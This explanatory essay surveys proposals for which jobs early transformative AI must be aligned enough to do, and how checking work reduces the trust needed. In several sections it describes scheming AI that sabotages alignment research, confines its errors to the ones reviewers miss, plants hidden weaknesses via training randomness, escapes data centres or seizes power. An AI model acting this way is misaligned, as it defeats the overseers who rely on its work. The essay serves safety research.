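# Which jobs the first transformative AI systems must be aligned enough to do

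## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Many researchers who study its dangers doubt that anyone yet knows how to make the most powerful versions trustworthy in everything they do. Some have therefore proposed a narrower aim, which is to make the first transformative systems trustworthy in a limited set of jobs that would help people prepare for more powerful systems. These jobs might include research on AI safety, computer security or help with international agreements. The proposal leaves open which jobs to choose and how trustworthy a system must be to do each one.

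*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI by the size of its effect and leaves open how closely the system resembles a human mind. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology, or if it could do most of the jobs people held in 2016 at a similar cost. A technology built on AI, such as mass surveillance, would also qualify if it drove a comparably large transition. A transformative system might therefore speed up one science enormously but be useless, or untrustworthy, at most other things.

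Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. This definition is based on *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted the word to cover a system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is still aligned if the employer actually prefers oranges. Good motives therefore don't guarantee good safety research, since an aligned AI could try to build another aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake. Christiano acknowledged that "trying" and "wants" are hard to define for a machine, and nobody has fully solved that problem since.

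A job here means a bounded kind of work, together with the supervision and access that come with it. Access is what the system can read, change or start. The minimal target is the least alignment that would make it acceptable to use a system for a given set of jobs.

### Why a few jobs might be enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, argues against aiming for "complete alignment", meaning superintelligent AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. He most wants safe help with the transition to advanced AI, including designing the next generation of systems, dealing with reckless developers, improving coordination and making wise decisions. Systems well short of superintelligence might give enough of that help to change the outcome. He also allows for a superintelligent system that people can use safely only for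 certain tasks, such as mathematics research, or only in very restrictive surroundings. He calls that "handling" the alignment problem rather than solving it.

The case for relying on early systems is mainly about speed. AI increasingly does the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one faster. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow, it will fall behind. Carlsmith wants to counter this feedback loop with a second one, in which safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to make the next systems safe. Those systems may help people find better ways to align a model or measure the risk it poses. They may also give people more time, by helping countries agree to slow down or by strengthening the world's defenses so that a rogue system can do less harm.

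Critics think this gets the order wrong. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who argue that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively, so the plan depends on a solution it doesn't provide. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about alignment, held in early 2024 that humans should first enhance their own intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions in force, unable to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot" and does not guarantee that it will exist. It might also pass too quickly to be useful, or people might fail to get good work out of the systems while it lasts. The sweet spot might fall at different levels of capability for different jobs, in which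 case the critics could be right about some jobs but not others. Helping countries coordinate, for example, may take less capability than alignment research.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a lemma, a small step in a longer argument, in a language that a program can check. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Even a model with bad motives could do this job acceptably. It could refuse or stall, but it would find it very hard to get a false lemma past the checker. The mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the lemma she had in mind, and keep the model away from everything except the proof.

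Now suppose the same model advises a president on whether a rival state is breaking an arms treaty. The evidence is secret, incomplete and ambiguous. No program can check the model's answer, and years may pass before anyone learns whether it was right. The model's motives matter a great deal in this job, because it could push the government towards a confrontation, or lull it into a false sense of security, just by choosing which reports to put first, without the president noticing.

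The model is the same in both cases, but changing either job would change that job's minimal target. If the model only selects satellite photographs for human analysts to study themselves, the treaty job requires much less trust. If the mathematician leaves the model running for a week on a networked machine that holds her passwords, proving lemmas becomes riskier, however strict the checker is. How aligned a system must be therefore depends on the system, the job and the safeguards together.

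Engineers in older industries have long judged a system's safety by the job it will do and the conditions it will work in. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car against the road layouts and speed limits it will meet. Work on the most advanced AI, by contrast, usually looks at dangers beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. The engineers' main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a standard definition that requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies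 the same requirement to advanced AI, where a safety case must specify the conditions under which its argument is valid.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further and argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies a context. They point out that a phishing email is just an email, and that the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. But they write mainly about misuse and say that their argument has less force for accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model itself. The reply has a point about the choice of jobs, because a model with hidden aims carries them from one job to the next. Part of the danger in the treaty case therefore comes from the model itself.

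### What an AI wants and what it is able to do

The two broad ways to keep an AI from doing harm in a job are what Carlsmith calls motivation control, which shapes what the AI wants, and option control, which shapes what it can do. Alignment, as used here, concerns motivation. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*: a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but good enough safeguards might also control a system that is not aligned.

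Carlsmith explains how the two combine through the example of an employee who wonders whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She puts her chances at about even. Success would bring her some $10 million and a life on the run, while failure could bring the police. She dislikes lying and stealing, and she may be quite content in her job. Carlsmith sets out the comparison in words and diagrams. In simplified symbols, theft is the rational choice for her when

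p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

Here p is her chance of success and A is the value she places on the pay-out. F is how bad failure would be for her, I is how much she minds what she would have to do along the way, and S is the value of carrying on as normal. Better locks lower p, smaller sums in the account lower A, a conscience raises I, and a good job raises S.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that plans ahead and could gain from taking power. Mild scruples may be enough in a job where p is close to zero, but far too little in one that offers an easy escape. Choosing the job, and the access that goes with it, is therefore a form of option control. Carlsmith thinks the debate has focused too much on two extremes: AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and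 by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to suit early AI systems. The mixture gets weaker as capability grows, because a system that could take over easily by many routes need not fear failure, and can take another route if its scruples rule one out.

### Three ways for delegated safety work to fail

Carlsmith has three basic worries about handing safety work to AI: people may be unable to judge the output, the AI may sabotage this work in particular, and an AI capable enough to help may also be able to seize power.

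*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even with no wish to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways, so some errors will go unnoticed. Even when results are correct, people can combine them badly and become overconfident. A job's exposure to this problem depends on its checkability, which is how easily and reliably someone can tell good output from bad without trusting the system that produced it.

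Sabotage means deliberately doing a job worse than one could, or planting harm in the result. The main worry is scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while pretending to share its developers' aims. A schemer might do excellent work on making AI more capable and spoil only the research that could expose or restrain it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares the problem with reviewing an employee's work. Looking for honest mistakes, or for efforts to impress the boss, is different from looking for the work of someone who wants the company to fail, and science has little experience with the latter. A schemer could also hold back good ideas, and a reviewer who can recognise bad research would still lack those ideas. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, but he was less sure about later ones.

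The danger that an AI will seize power varies most from job to job. An AI might copy itself out of its developer's computers or manipulate the people it works with, and some jobs make this far easier than others. For example, a system that already does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to undermine that security. Carlsmith says that using AI militarily to enforce limits on AI development may be one of the most dangerous jobs. If every system able to help is also able to take over, people need substantial alignment before they can begin, and the critics of the whole approach are right.

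These problems make one another worse, since work that people cannot judge is easier to sabotage. The useful abilities may also come too late, or developers may spend too little time and money on using them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay complained that its categories fit the current debate about AI better than the behaviour of future systems, and Carlsmith conceded that the essay ran this risk. His three worries are still useful as questions, and later sections apply them to each job: Can people judge the output? Would a scheming system have the motive and the opportunity to spoil it? What could the system seize with the access that the job provides?

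### What AI can do in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, though "reliably" is a stricter standard than "often". AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the leading developers' own research. Its abilities remain uneven, and methods for aligning and monitoring it are imperfect.

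### What the evidence can and cannot show

Evidence about risk arrives more slowly than new capabilities do. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for firm data. A judgement about which jobs AI systems must be aligned enough to do has to draw on several kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things.

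Published plans show what developers and researchers intend to do and which jobs they think are worth the risk, but they aren't evidence that an AI can do those jobs safely. Arguments can show that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, for example the conclusion that a job needs less trust when its output is easy to check, but that doesn't tell us whether real systems fit the assumptions.

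Controlled experiments can show that a behaviour occurs and what causes it, but it is much harder to tell whether it would occur in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and an AI's ability to copy itself. They assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability. They add that researchers may be unable to responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours. The systems in their review date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the findings are already behind the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues add that models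 have become better at telling a test from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

Records of deployed systems come from real work, with real users and attackers. But they seldom show what would have happened without the AI, companies choose much of what to publish, and successful sabotage might leave no trace in them. Trials compare people who have AI help with people who do not, so they can measure how much the AI helps on the task tested. Simulations can cover situations too dangerous or too rare for a trial, such as an international crisis, but the players know their decisions have no real consequences.

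Some proposed jobs involve developing technologies that do not exist yet. One is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Feasibility studies can identify the missing steps and likely costs, but they give only weak grounds for predicting a date. Researchers use scenarios and mathematical models to study lead time, which is the time a careful developer can spend on safety before it or a rival builds more dangerous systems. These methods help show which assumptions most affect the results, but their forecasts are only as good as the numbers people put into them.

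## Published lists of jobs and who proposed them

Researchers have been proposing jobs for the first transformative AI systems since the mid-2010s. The earliest proposal gave AI the single enormous job of stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In 2022 and 2023, researchers proposed only that AI help with alignment research. Proposals published since 2025 list many jobs, from repairing software to inspecting weapons, and differ on how much people should trust an AI before it starts work.

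### A single decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of the material on AI alignment for Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, from the mid-2010s, starts from the idea that each small increase in the first advanced AI's power makes it a little more dangerous. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of thinking, should therefore be used only to stop the AGIs that soon follow it from destroying the world. It should do so by the least dangerous plan available.

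On this principle, the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if it involves more risky-looking actions. Designing an alarming new machine, for instance, could be safer work for an AI than writing a speech to win over a parliament, because the machine may take only engineering, whereas the speech takes skill at influencing people. The same principle applies to how the AI searches for strategies. Arbital treats it as dangerous for an AI to pursue a goal "using strategies from across every possible domain", so the AI should mostly search within one domain. When it has to search more widely, it should get permission from its operators, who should check the results before going further.

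Alignment researchers call a job on this scale a "pivotal act". The AI would need to carry out a limited task as its operators intended, but it would not need to share human values in full. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's remark that he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal feat of engineering with "a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people".

Preventing all later dangerous AI would mean stopping every rival project in the world. A system able to do that would be very powerful, and its creators would have to rely on it to shut down afterwards. Even if it did, the people whose projects it had stopped might be furious and start again in a worse frame of mind. Its creators might then switch it back on to hold them off, and end up ruling by force. Rivals who learned of the plan in advance would also have a reason to hurry. One critic therefore wanted "minimal"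 to mean the least dangerous system that people can align in any meaningful way, since building it would at least teach them how to make a stronger one.

Paul Christiano objected more broadly in 2022 that the risk could fall a great deal without any one act being pivotal, and that looking for such an act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do. Carlsmith agrees and writes of a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and systems each make a small improvement. Each job then becomes smaller and less dangerous, but the plan no longer has a clear end point, because nobody knows how many small improvements would be enough.

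### Alignment research alone

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed a much smaller job in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version that is good enough to use. Leike wanted to build a system that could help people find better alignment techniques, rather than try to solve the whole problem once and for all.

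One reader worked out what the proposal has to assume. People must be able to build a model that can do alignment research without being dangerous itself. They must align it well enough to get useful research from it, using a training method in which AI helps people judge the work of AI. They must do this before anyone builds a model so dangerous that aligning it requires better techniques than these. The useful model must also have enough time to produce about as much progress as all the alignment research before it. Some of these assumptions concern ability and timing rather than alignment, so the proposal could fail even with a perfectly trustworthy system if a rival built something dangerous a few months earlier.

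Another commenter thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI was about as important as doing the research directly. But AI might become good at causing trouble before it became good at alignment, and some steps might have to be done in sequence, so adding more AI workers would not speed them up. The commenter also wanted people to keep doing alignment research themselves, because they would need to recognise good work by an AI. Others doubted that people could tell a sound proposal from a persuasive bad one (see the next section).

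In 2023, OpenAI adopted a version of this plan and created a "superalignment" team, which Leike co-led. The team's goal, which Carlsmith quotes, was "to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to run more of this research and align superintelligence step by step. The stated goal specifies how capable the system should be but not how aligned. OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

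Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a similar stage in *The Checklist* (2024). In his account, the first transformative models speed up research on both AI safety and AI capabilities. They succeed mostly in human-like ways that people can at least loosely follow, which makes it easier to delegate work to them. Bowman expected this stage to arrive gradually but thought it might end abruptly.

### Many jobs at once

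By 2025 the lists had become much longer. In March of that year, Carlsmith sorted possible jobs by whether they help people build AI safely, judge how dangerous it is, or hold back when it is too dangerous to continue.

He puts alignment research first, but he would also use AI to make the wider world harder for a rogue AI to attack. It could repair insecure software, watch for rogue AIs, detect attempts to manipulate people and speed up vaccine development. Well-behaved AIs competing in ordinary business would also help by leaving fewer easy profits for a rogue one, although he doubts that this deserves much effort. To help judge danger, AI could run safety tests, assess safety cases, or help create misaligned models for researchers to study. He singles out forecasting because events eventually show whether a forecast was right, so people can score an AI's forecasts and use the scores to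 train it and to decide whether to believe it.

Holding back could mean using AI to advise decision-makers, find agreements that suit both sides, or design computer chips that reveal what they are being used for. It could also mean using AI to hack a dangerous project and shut it down. Carlsmith's headings therefore describe what a job is for, but give very little indication of how much trust it needs. An AI that helps invent a better inspection device can do far less damage than one with permission to attack other people's computers.

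Carlsmith thinks some of this work can begin before humans make a radical breakthrough in alignment. In the sweet spot, the work can rely heavily on safeguards. He calls the range beyond it the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people are relying on them to choose not to. He would continue there only with enough progress in shaping what the AIs want.

In the same month, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, sorted jobs into three clusters. The first helps people see problems coming, through forecasting, fact-checking and work on hard philosophical questions. The second helps people coordinate. For example, an AI could negotiate using private information without revealing it to the other side, or inspect weapons without leaking a country's secrets. The third tackles particular dangers through AI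 safety research, information security, and systems that detect dangerous viruses or stop people from making them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus on when each tool arrives rather than ranking the jobs, because a small speed-up could bring a protective tool into use before the danger it protects against appears. People could speed up a chosen tool by collecting training data, designing tests to grade its work, or persuading companies to devote computing power to it. One group can often do this on its own, whereas delaying a harmful tool may take a consensus.

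They also warn that some of these jobs could do harm even if the AI works as intended. Better coordination could help a small clique seize and keep power. Tools that make promises credible would also make threats credible, and people could commit to bad choices before they are wise enough to choose well. These dangers come from the people using the AI, so aligning it more closely with their wishes wouldn't remove them.

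Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, gave a shorter list in an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. She said AI should work on alignment, which she called "the foundation of everything else". It should also find and patch weaknesses in critical systems such as power grids, help detect and counter new diseases, and help people make collective decisions, including by finding compromises that many people could accept. She noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to give AI a growing part in their safety work.

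Her host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that it would be harder to get useful help from a misaligned AI on alignment research than on other problems. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly. She said it would also have a reason to spoil work that made people more rational, because clearer thinkers might notice that it was misaligned. If she is right, moving an AI from alignment research to another protective job doesn't remove the motive for sabotage, though sabotage may be harder in some jobs than in others.

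Cotra did not assume that the AIs would be aligned at the start. People would try to align them, add safeguards and examine their inner workings until they felt able to rely on the results. Checking everything would slow the work, but stopping the checks could give the AIs the power to take over. She thought the plan would most likely fail because companies would not put enough AI labour into it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. Another danger is that AI could become excellent at improving AI while remaining poor at the other jobs on her list. She expected work in philosophy, negotiation and policy to lag behind work that looks like programming.

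### Plan A and its final job

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the longest of these plans. Six researchers, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It is a detailed story about the future that recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

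Under Plan A, the countries allow AI to reach about the level of the most gifted humans and then pause. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A story but is not a listed author, describes what the AIs do during the pause. Billions of them work on alignment. Others forecast the effects of policies, advise voters and politicians, cure diseases and take over most office work. AIs from different companies and countries also watch one another and report suspicious behaviour to people.

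The plan requires more alignment at each stage. At first, safety depends mainly on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. The first research task is to make the AIs trustworthy enough not to fake their alignment research. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that the next stage is to make the AIs genuinely honest and cooperative before people set huge numbers of them to alignment research, even if nobody can guarantee their behaviour in every situation. He thinks that humans alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might do it in a few years.

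The last job is to look after the powers that could destroy a country. *Introducing Plan A* describes people handing AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government once they are very sure that the AIs are fully aligned. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse an order to launch them for no reason. This is the opposite of a minimal target, because the AIs must be fully aligned before they take the job.

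Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author accepted that making AIs competent enough at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default, but hoped that many years with human-level AI would give people time to make progress.

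The team has a separate, rougher plan for a world without such an agreement. An unofficial summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, describes a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. Here the AIs' jobs include buying more time. They would develop ways to verify an international agreement, demonstrate the risks of AI to governments, speed up industry, and design weapons that could strike data centres. The roadmap says that AIs could hijack these weapons, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. With less time, the company would have to give its AIs more dangerous work while knowing less about whether it could trust them.

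### Those who would not give AI these jobs

Leahy and colleagues call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI's help before achieving alignment. Carlsmith quotes their complaint that this strategy "never pays the cost of alignment", meaning that it assumes someone solves the problem at some point without explaining how.

Cotra and the AI Futures Project have a partial answer, since neither assumes that the first AIs are aligned. They would use guards and monitoring, and accept slower work, to get research safely from early systems that they don't fully trust. The objection is stronger against the later stages of Plan A. The AIs must be honest before they begin alignment research on a huge scale, and fully aligned before the handover, but the AIs themselves do much of the work needed to meet those conditions. Safeguards can get the process started, but producing well-founded trust depends on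 people being able to recognise good alignment research.

Carlsmith thinks anyone who would give up AI's help entirely has a heavy burden of proof, because they would be abandoning the most powerful tool available, even if it is also the most dangerous. He doubts that countries can sustain a long pause. He wants people to seriously try automating alignment research before concluding that it can't work.

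MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, go further than Leahy and colleagues. Yudkowsky had once looked for the least dangerous job that an AGI could do to save the world, but by 2024 he wanted smarter humans to do the work first. The enhancement of human intelligence that he and Soares proposed would take a long time, so their view also calls for a long halt to AI development. MIRI researchers drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would prevent superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry, but they consider a race more dangerous.

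The AI Futures Project takes a full stop seriously and calls it Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the team considers Plan S better if the countries can keep their agreement for a long time and more capable AI would add little to safety research, and Plan A better if the agreement is likely to break down and more capable AI would be both useful and safe to work with. The team expects that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. People who share a fear of superintelligence can therefore disagree about whether AI should have these jobs because they disagree about how long a treaty would last.

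### Where the lists agree

| Author | Date | Jobs | Which comes first | Alignment assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Arbital | Mid-2010s | Stopping later AGIs from destroying the world | That one job | Enough to carry out a limited task as intended |
| Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment* | 2022 | Alignment research | That one job | Enough to get useful research from a model that isn't itself dangerous |
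| OpenAI | 2023 | Alignment research | That one job | No level in its stated goal |
| Carlsmith | March 2025 | Alignment research, defence, risk evaluation, help with restraint, human enhancement | Alignment research | Little while safeguards prevent a takeover; much more after that |
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | March 2025 | Forecasting and reasoning, coordination, protection from particular dangers | No ranking | No general level; some jobs need trusted or robust systems |
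| Cotra, 80,000 Hours | Recorded October 2025, published February 2026 | Alignment research, cyberdefence, biodefence, collective decisions | Alignment research | None taken for granted at the start |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Alignment research, advice, medicine, most office work, final control of nuclear weapons | Making AIs trustworthy enough for alignment research | Little at first, honesty before mass research, full alignment before the handover |

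Every list from Leike's onwards includes alignment research. The four lists from 2025 and 2026 also include forecasting or some other help with human judgement. Carlsmith, Cotra, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt all want AI to improve computer security and defend against disease, and hope it can help people reach agreements. In Plan A, by contrast, the United States and China make their main agreement before human-level AIs exist, so those AIs can't negotiate it.

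Some jobs appear on only one of these lists. Only Carlsmith lists competing in the economy to leave less for rogue AIs. Only Plan A includes having AI run most of the economy and, at the end, giving it the final say over nuclear weapons. Carlsmith expects AI to make the world richer and better run, but he doubts safety work should focus on this because it affects the danger only indirectly.

The lists' authors know one another's work, so the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence for their shared priorities than if the four groups had reached them independently. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank Carlsmith and Ryan Greenblatt for comments and conversations, and Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*. Carlsmith thanks Cotton-Barratt for discussing his essay and describes their views as quite similar.

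The plans may also be harder to carry out than they look. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) argues that abstract plans can hide difficulties and contradictions until someone works through them in a concrete scenario. He wants people to write such scenarios for rival plans too. A scenario can reveal a missing step, but its writer chooses the conditions. *AI 2040*, for example, assumes that America makes good decisions throughout, although it tries to portray China's behavior realistically.

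The lists are also vague about how aligned an AI must be to do each job. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would let "sufficiently robust" AI enforce parts of a treaty, and the roadmap proposes handing control to AIs that are "sufficiently aligned". An operator could not recognise such a system from either phrase. This vagueness matters less when people can reliably check each piece of work before they use it.

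## Arguments from checking

If people effectively check each piece of an AI's work before using it, they don't need to trust the AI as much. Bad work then wastes their time but does little further harm, whether the AI made a mistake or meant to deceive them. This is the main argument for giving important jobs to systems that people only partly trust.

A simple model shows how much trust a check can replace. Suppose a share b of an AI's outputs is bad, and checking catches a share d of those. The share of all outputs that are bad and slip through is

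b × (1 − d)

Suppose people can tolerate one undetected bad output in every 1,000 outputs. If their checks catch 99% of bad outputs, they can use a system that produces bad work 10% of the time. If the checks catch only 50%, the system can produce bad work no more than 0.2% of the time. Better alignment and greater skill both reduce the rate of bad outputs, while checkability determines the share that people catch, so a job's minimal alignment target depends heavily on how well people can check the results.

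In practice, d is often well below 99%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and had several AI systems review them. The best single reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. At GPT-5.5's catch rate, people could stay within one in 1,000 only if less than about 0.34% of the work was bad. With all the systems together, that limit would rise to about 1.4%. Developers have upgraded several of these systems since the test, so current ones may do better.

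People also make mistakes when checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore uses one rate for how often a check passes a false claim and another for how often the person performs the check wrongly. If a test passes 1% of false claims but a tired reviewer performs it wrongly 10% of the time, d could be as low as 89%. When the reviewer questions the AI directly, its answers can influence what the reviewer asks next, so both rates have to hold however the conversation goes.

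The model fails if the AI is scheming, because the model treats d as a fixed number. In the peer review test, seven errors escaped every reviewer. An AI that knew which seven could make only those errors, and d would be zero. A scheming AI could also do excellent work for months and commit a single act of sabotage when it would matter most, so a low b in the past would offer little reassurance.

The model is also a poor guide when a single bad output could cause a disaster. If one output in 1,000 is bad and undetected, someone who uses 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of using at least one bad one. That may be fine for changes to a website, which engineers can repair, but not for the method used to train a much more powerful AI.

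### Judging and producing

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people can evaluate research more easily than they can produce it, and his plan for automating alignment research depends on this. If he is right, AI can produce most of the research while people evaluate it and discard anything they cannot evaluate rigorously.

His most formal example comes from computer science. The class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains problems a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the everyday example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but checking a finished one is trivial.

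Leike thinks the pattern extends well beyond mathematics. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of papers, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

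Critics reply that the analogy with NP is circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some other problems are harder to check than to solve. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Leike himself gives exceptions. For example, writing your signature is easier than telling whether someone else has forged it.

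Defenders of Leike's view answer that if it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This works well when the work is confusing, but not when it looks clear and contains a hidden trap, because the customer then sees no reason to send it back. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI could plant a secret weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. If the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could even be easier than finding the flaw.

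A second AI might find the trap instead. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike pointed out that it is much easier to confirm a bug that an assistant has reported than to find every bug yourself. A sceptic doubted that people can always confirm a reported flaw, reasoning that juries are unreliable and so must sometimes fail to recognise a flaw even when a lawyer points it out. A defender of the view that judging is easier replied by citing contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. After looking at some of the results, the defender thought that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. But the assistant still has to find the flaw and be willing to report it. If it reports that nothing is wrong, people still can't easily confirm that there are no flaws.

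Leike's principle therefore works best when people can say in advance what a good result must do, or when someone can demonstrate a flaw to them. It helps much less when they need to know that the work has no serious flaws.

### From proof to argument

Formal proof is the strongest way to check a piece of work, followed by experiments with fast feedback, expert review, and argument alone. Each step down leaves more to human judgement, and so requires more trust in the AI.

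Lean, the best-known proof checker in current AI research, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, which are the basic assumptions of mathematics. This guarantee holds even if the proof is a million lines long, unreadable, and written by a scheming AI, so mathematicians can accept AI-written theorems without trusting the AI. They still have to trust the kernel, although other programs can repeat its checks. An author could cheat by adding a new axiom or leaving a gap, but Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

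Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from those assumptions, but not that the statement means what people intended. In Lean's counting numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can state and prove something quite different from the theorem they had in mind. Lean would also correctly accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2. A person who understands the definitions therefore has to read the statement. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it becomes harder if the AI wrote the definitions too.

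The gap is wider outside mathematics. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important, and nobody has a formal definition of a trustworthy AI or a fair treaty. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a related point about proving AI systems themselves safe. The speaker doubts that explicitly written software, which is easier to prove things about, will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will need other ways to manage the risks from learned systems.

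Most research can't be checked by proof alone. Carlsmith divides it into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people judge progress by a clear measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. Much AI capabilities research is of this kind, and so is some alignment research. For instance, researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tests and try to lower that rate.

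By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and thought that researchers could measure much alignment work. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, perhaps by threatening to shut it down, and another AI judges the result. He calls this the best measure available but "very imperfect". The score still depends on the second AI's judgement, and if researchers optimise hard enough for it, they may get a model that behaves well only in the situations the auditor tests.

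Carlsmith's second category is normal science, such as most biology and physics. Scientists can't use a single number to decide whether an experiment was well designed or what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging this kind of work, and he puts most experimental alignment research in this category.

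The third category, conceptual research, includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some overall strategies for making AI safe. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and experts often disagree for a very long time. Carlsmith is most worried about handing this kind of alignment research to AI.

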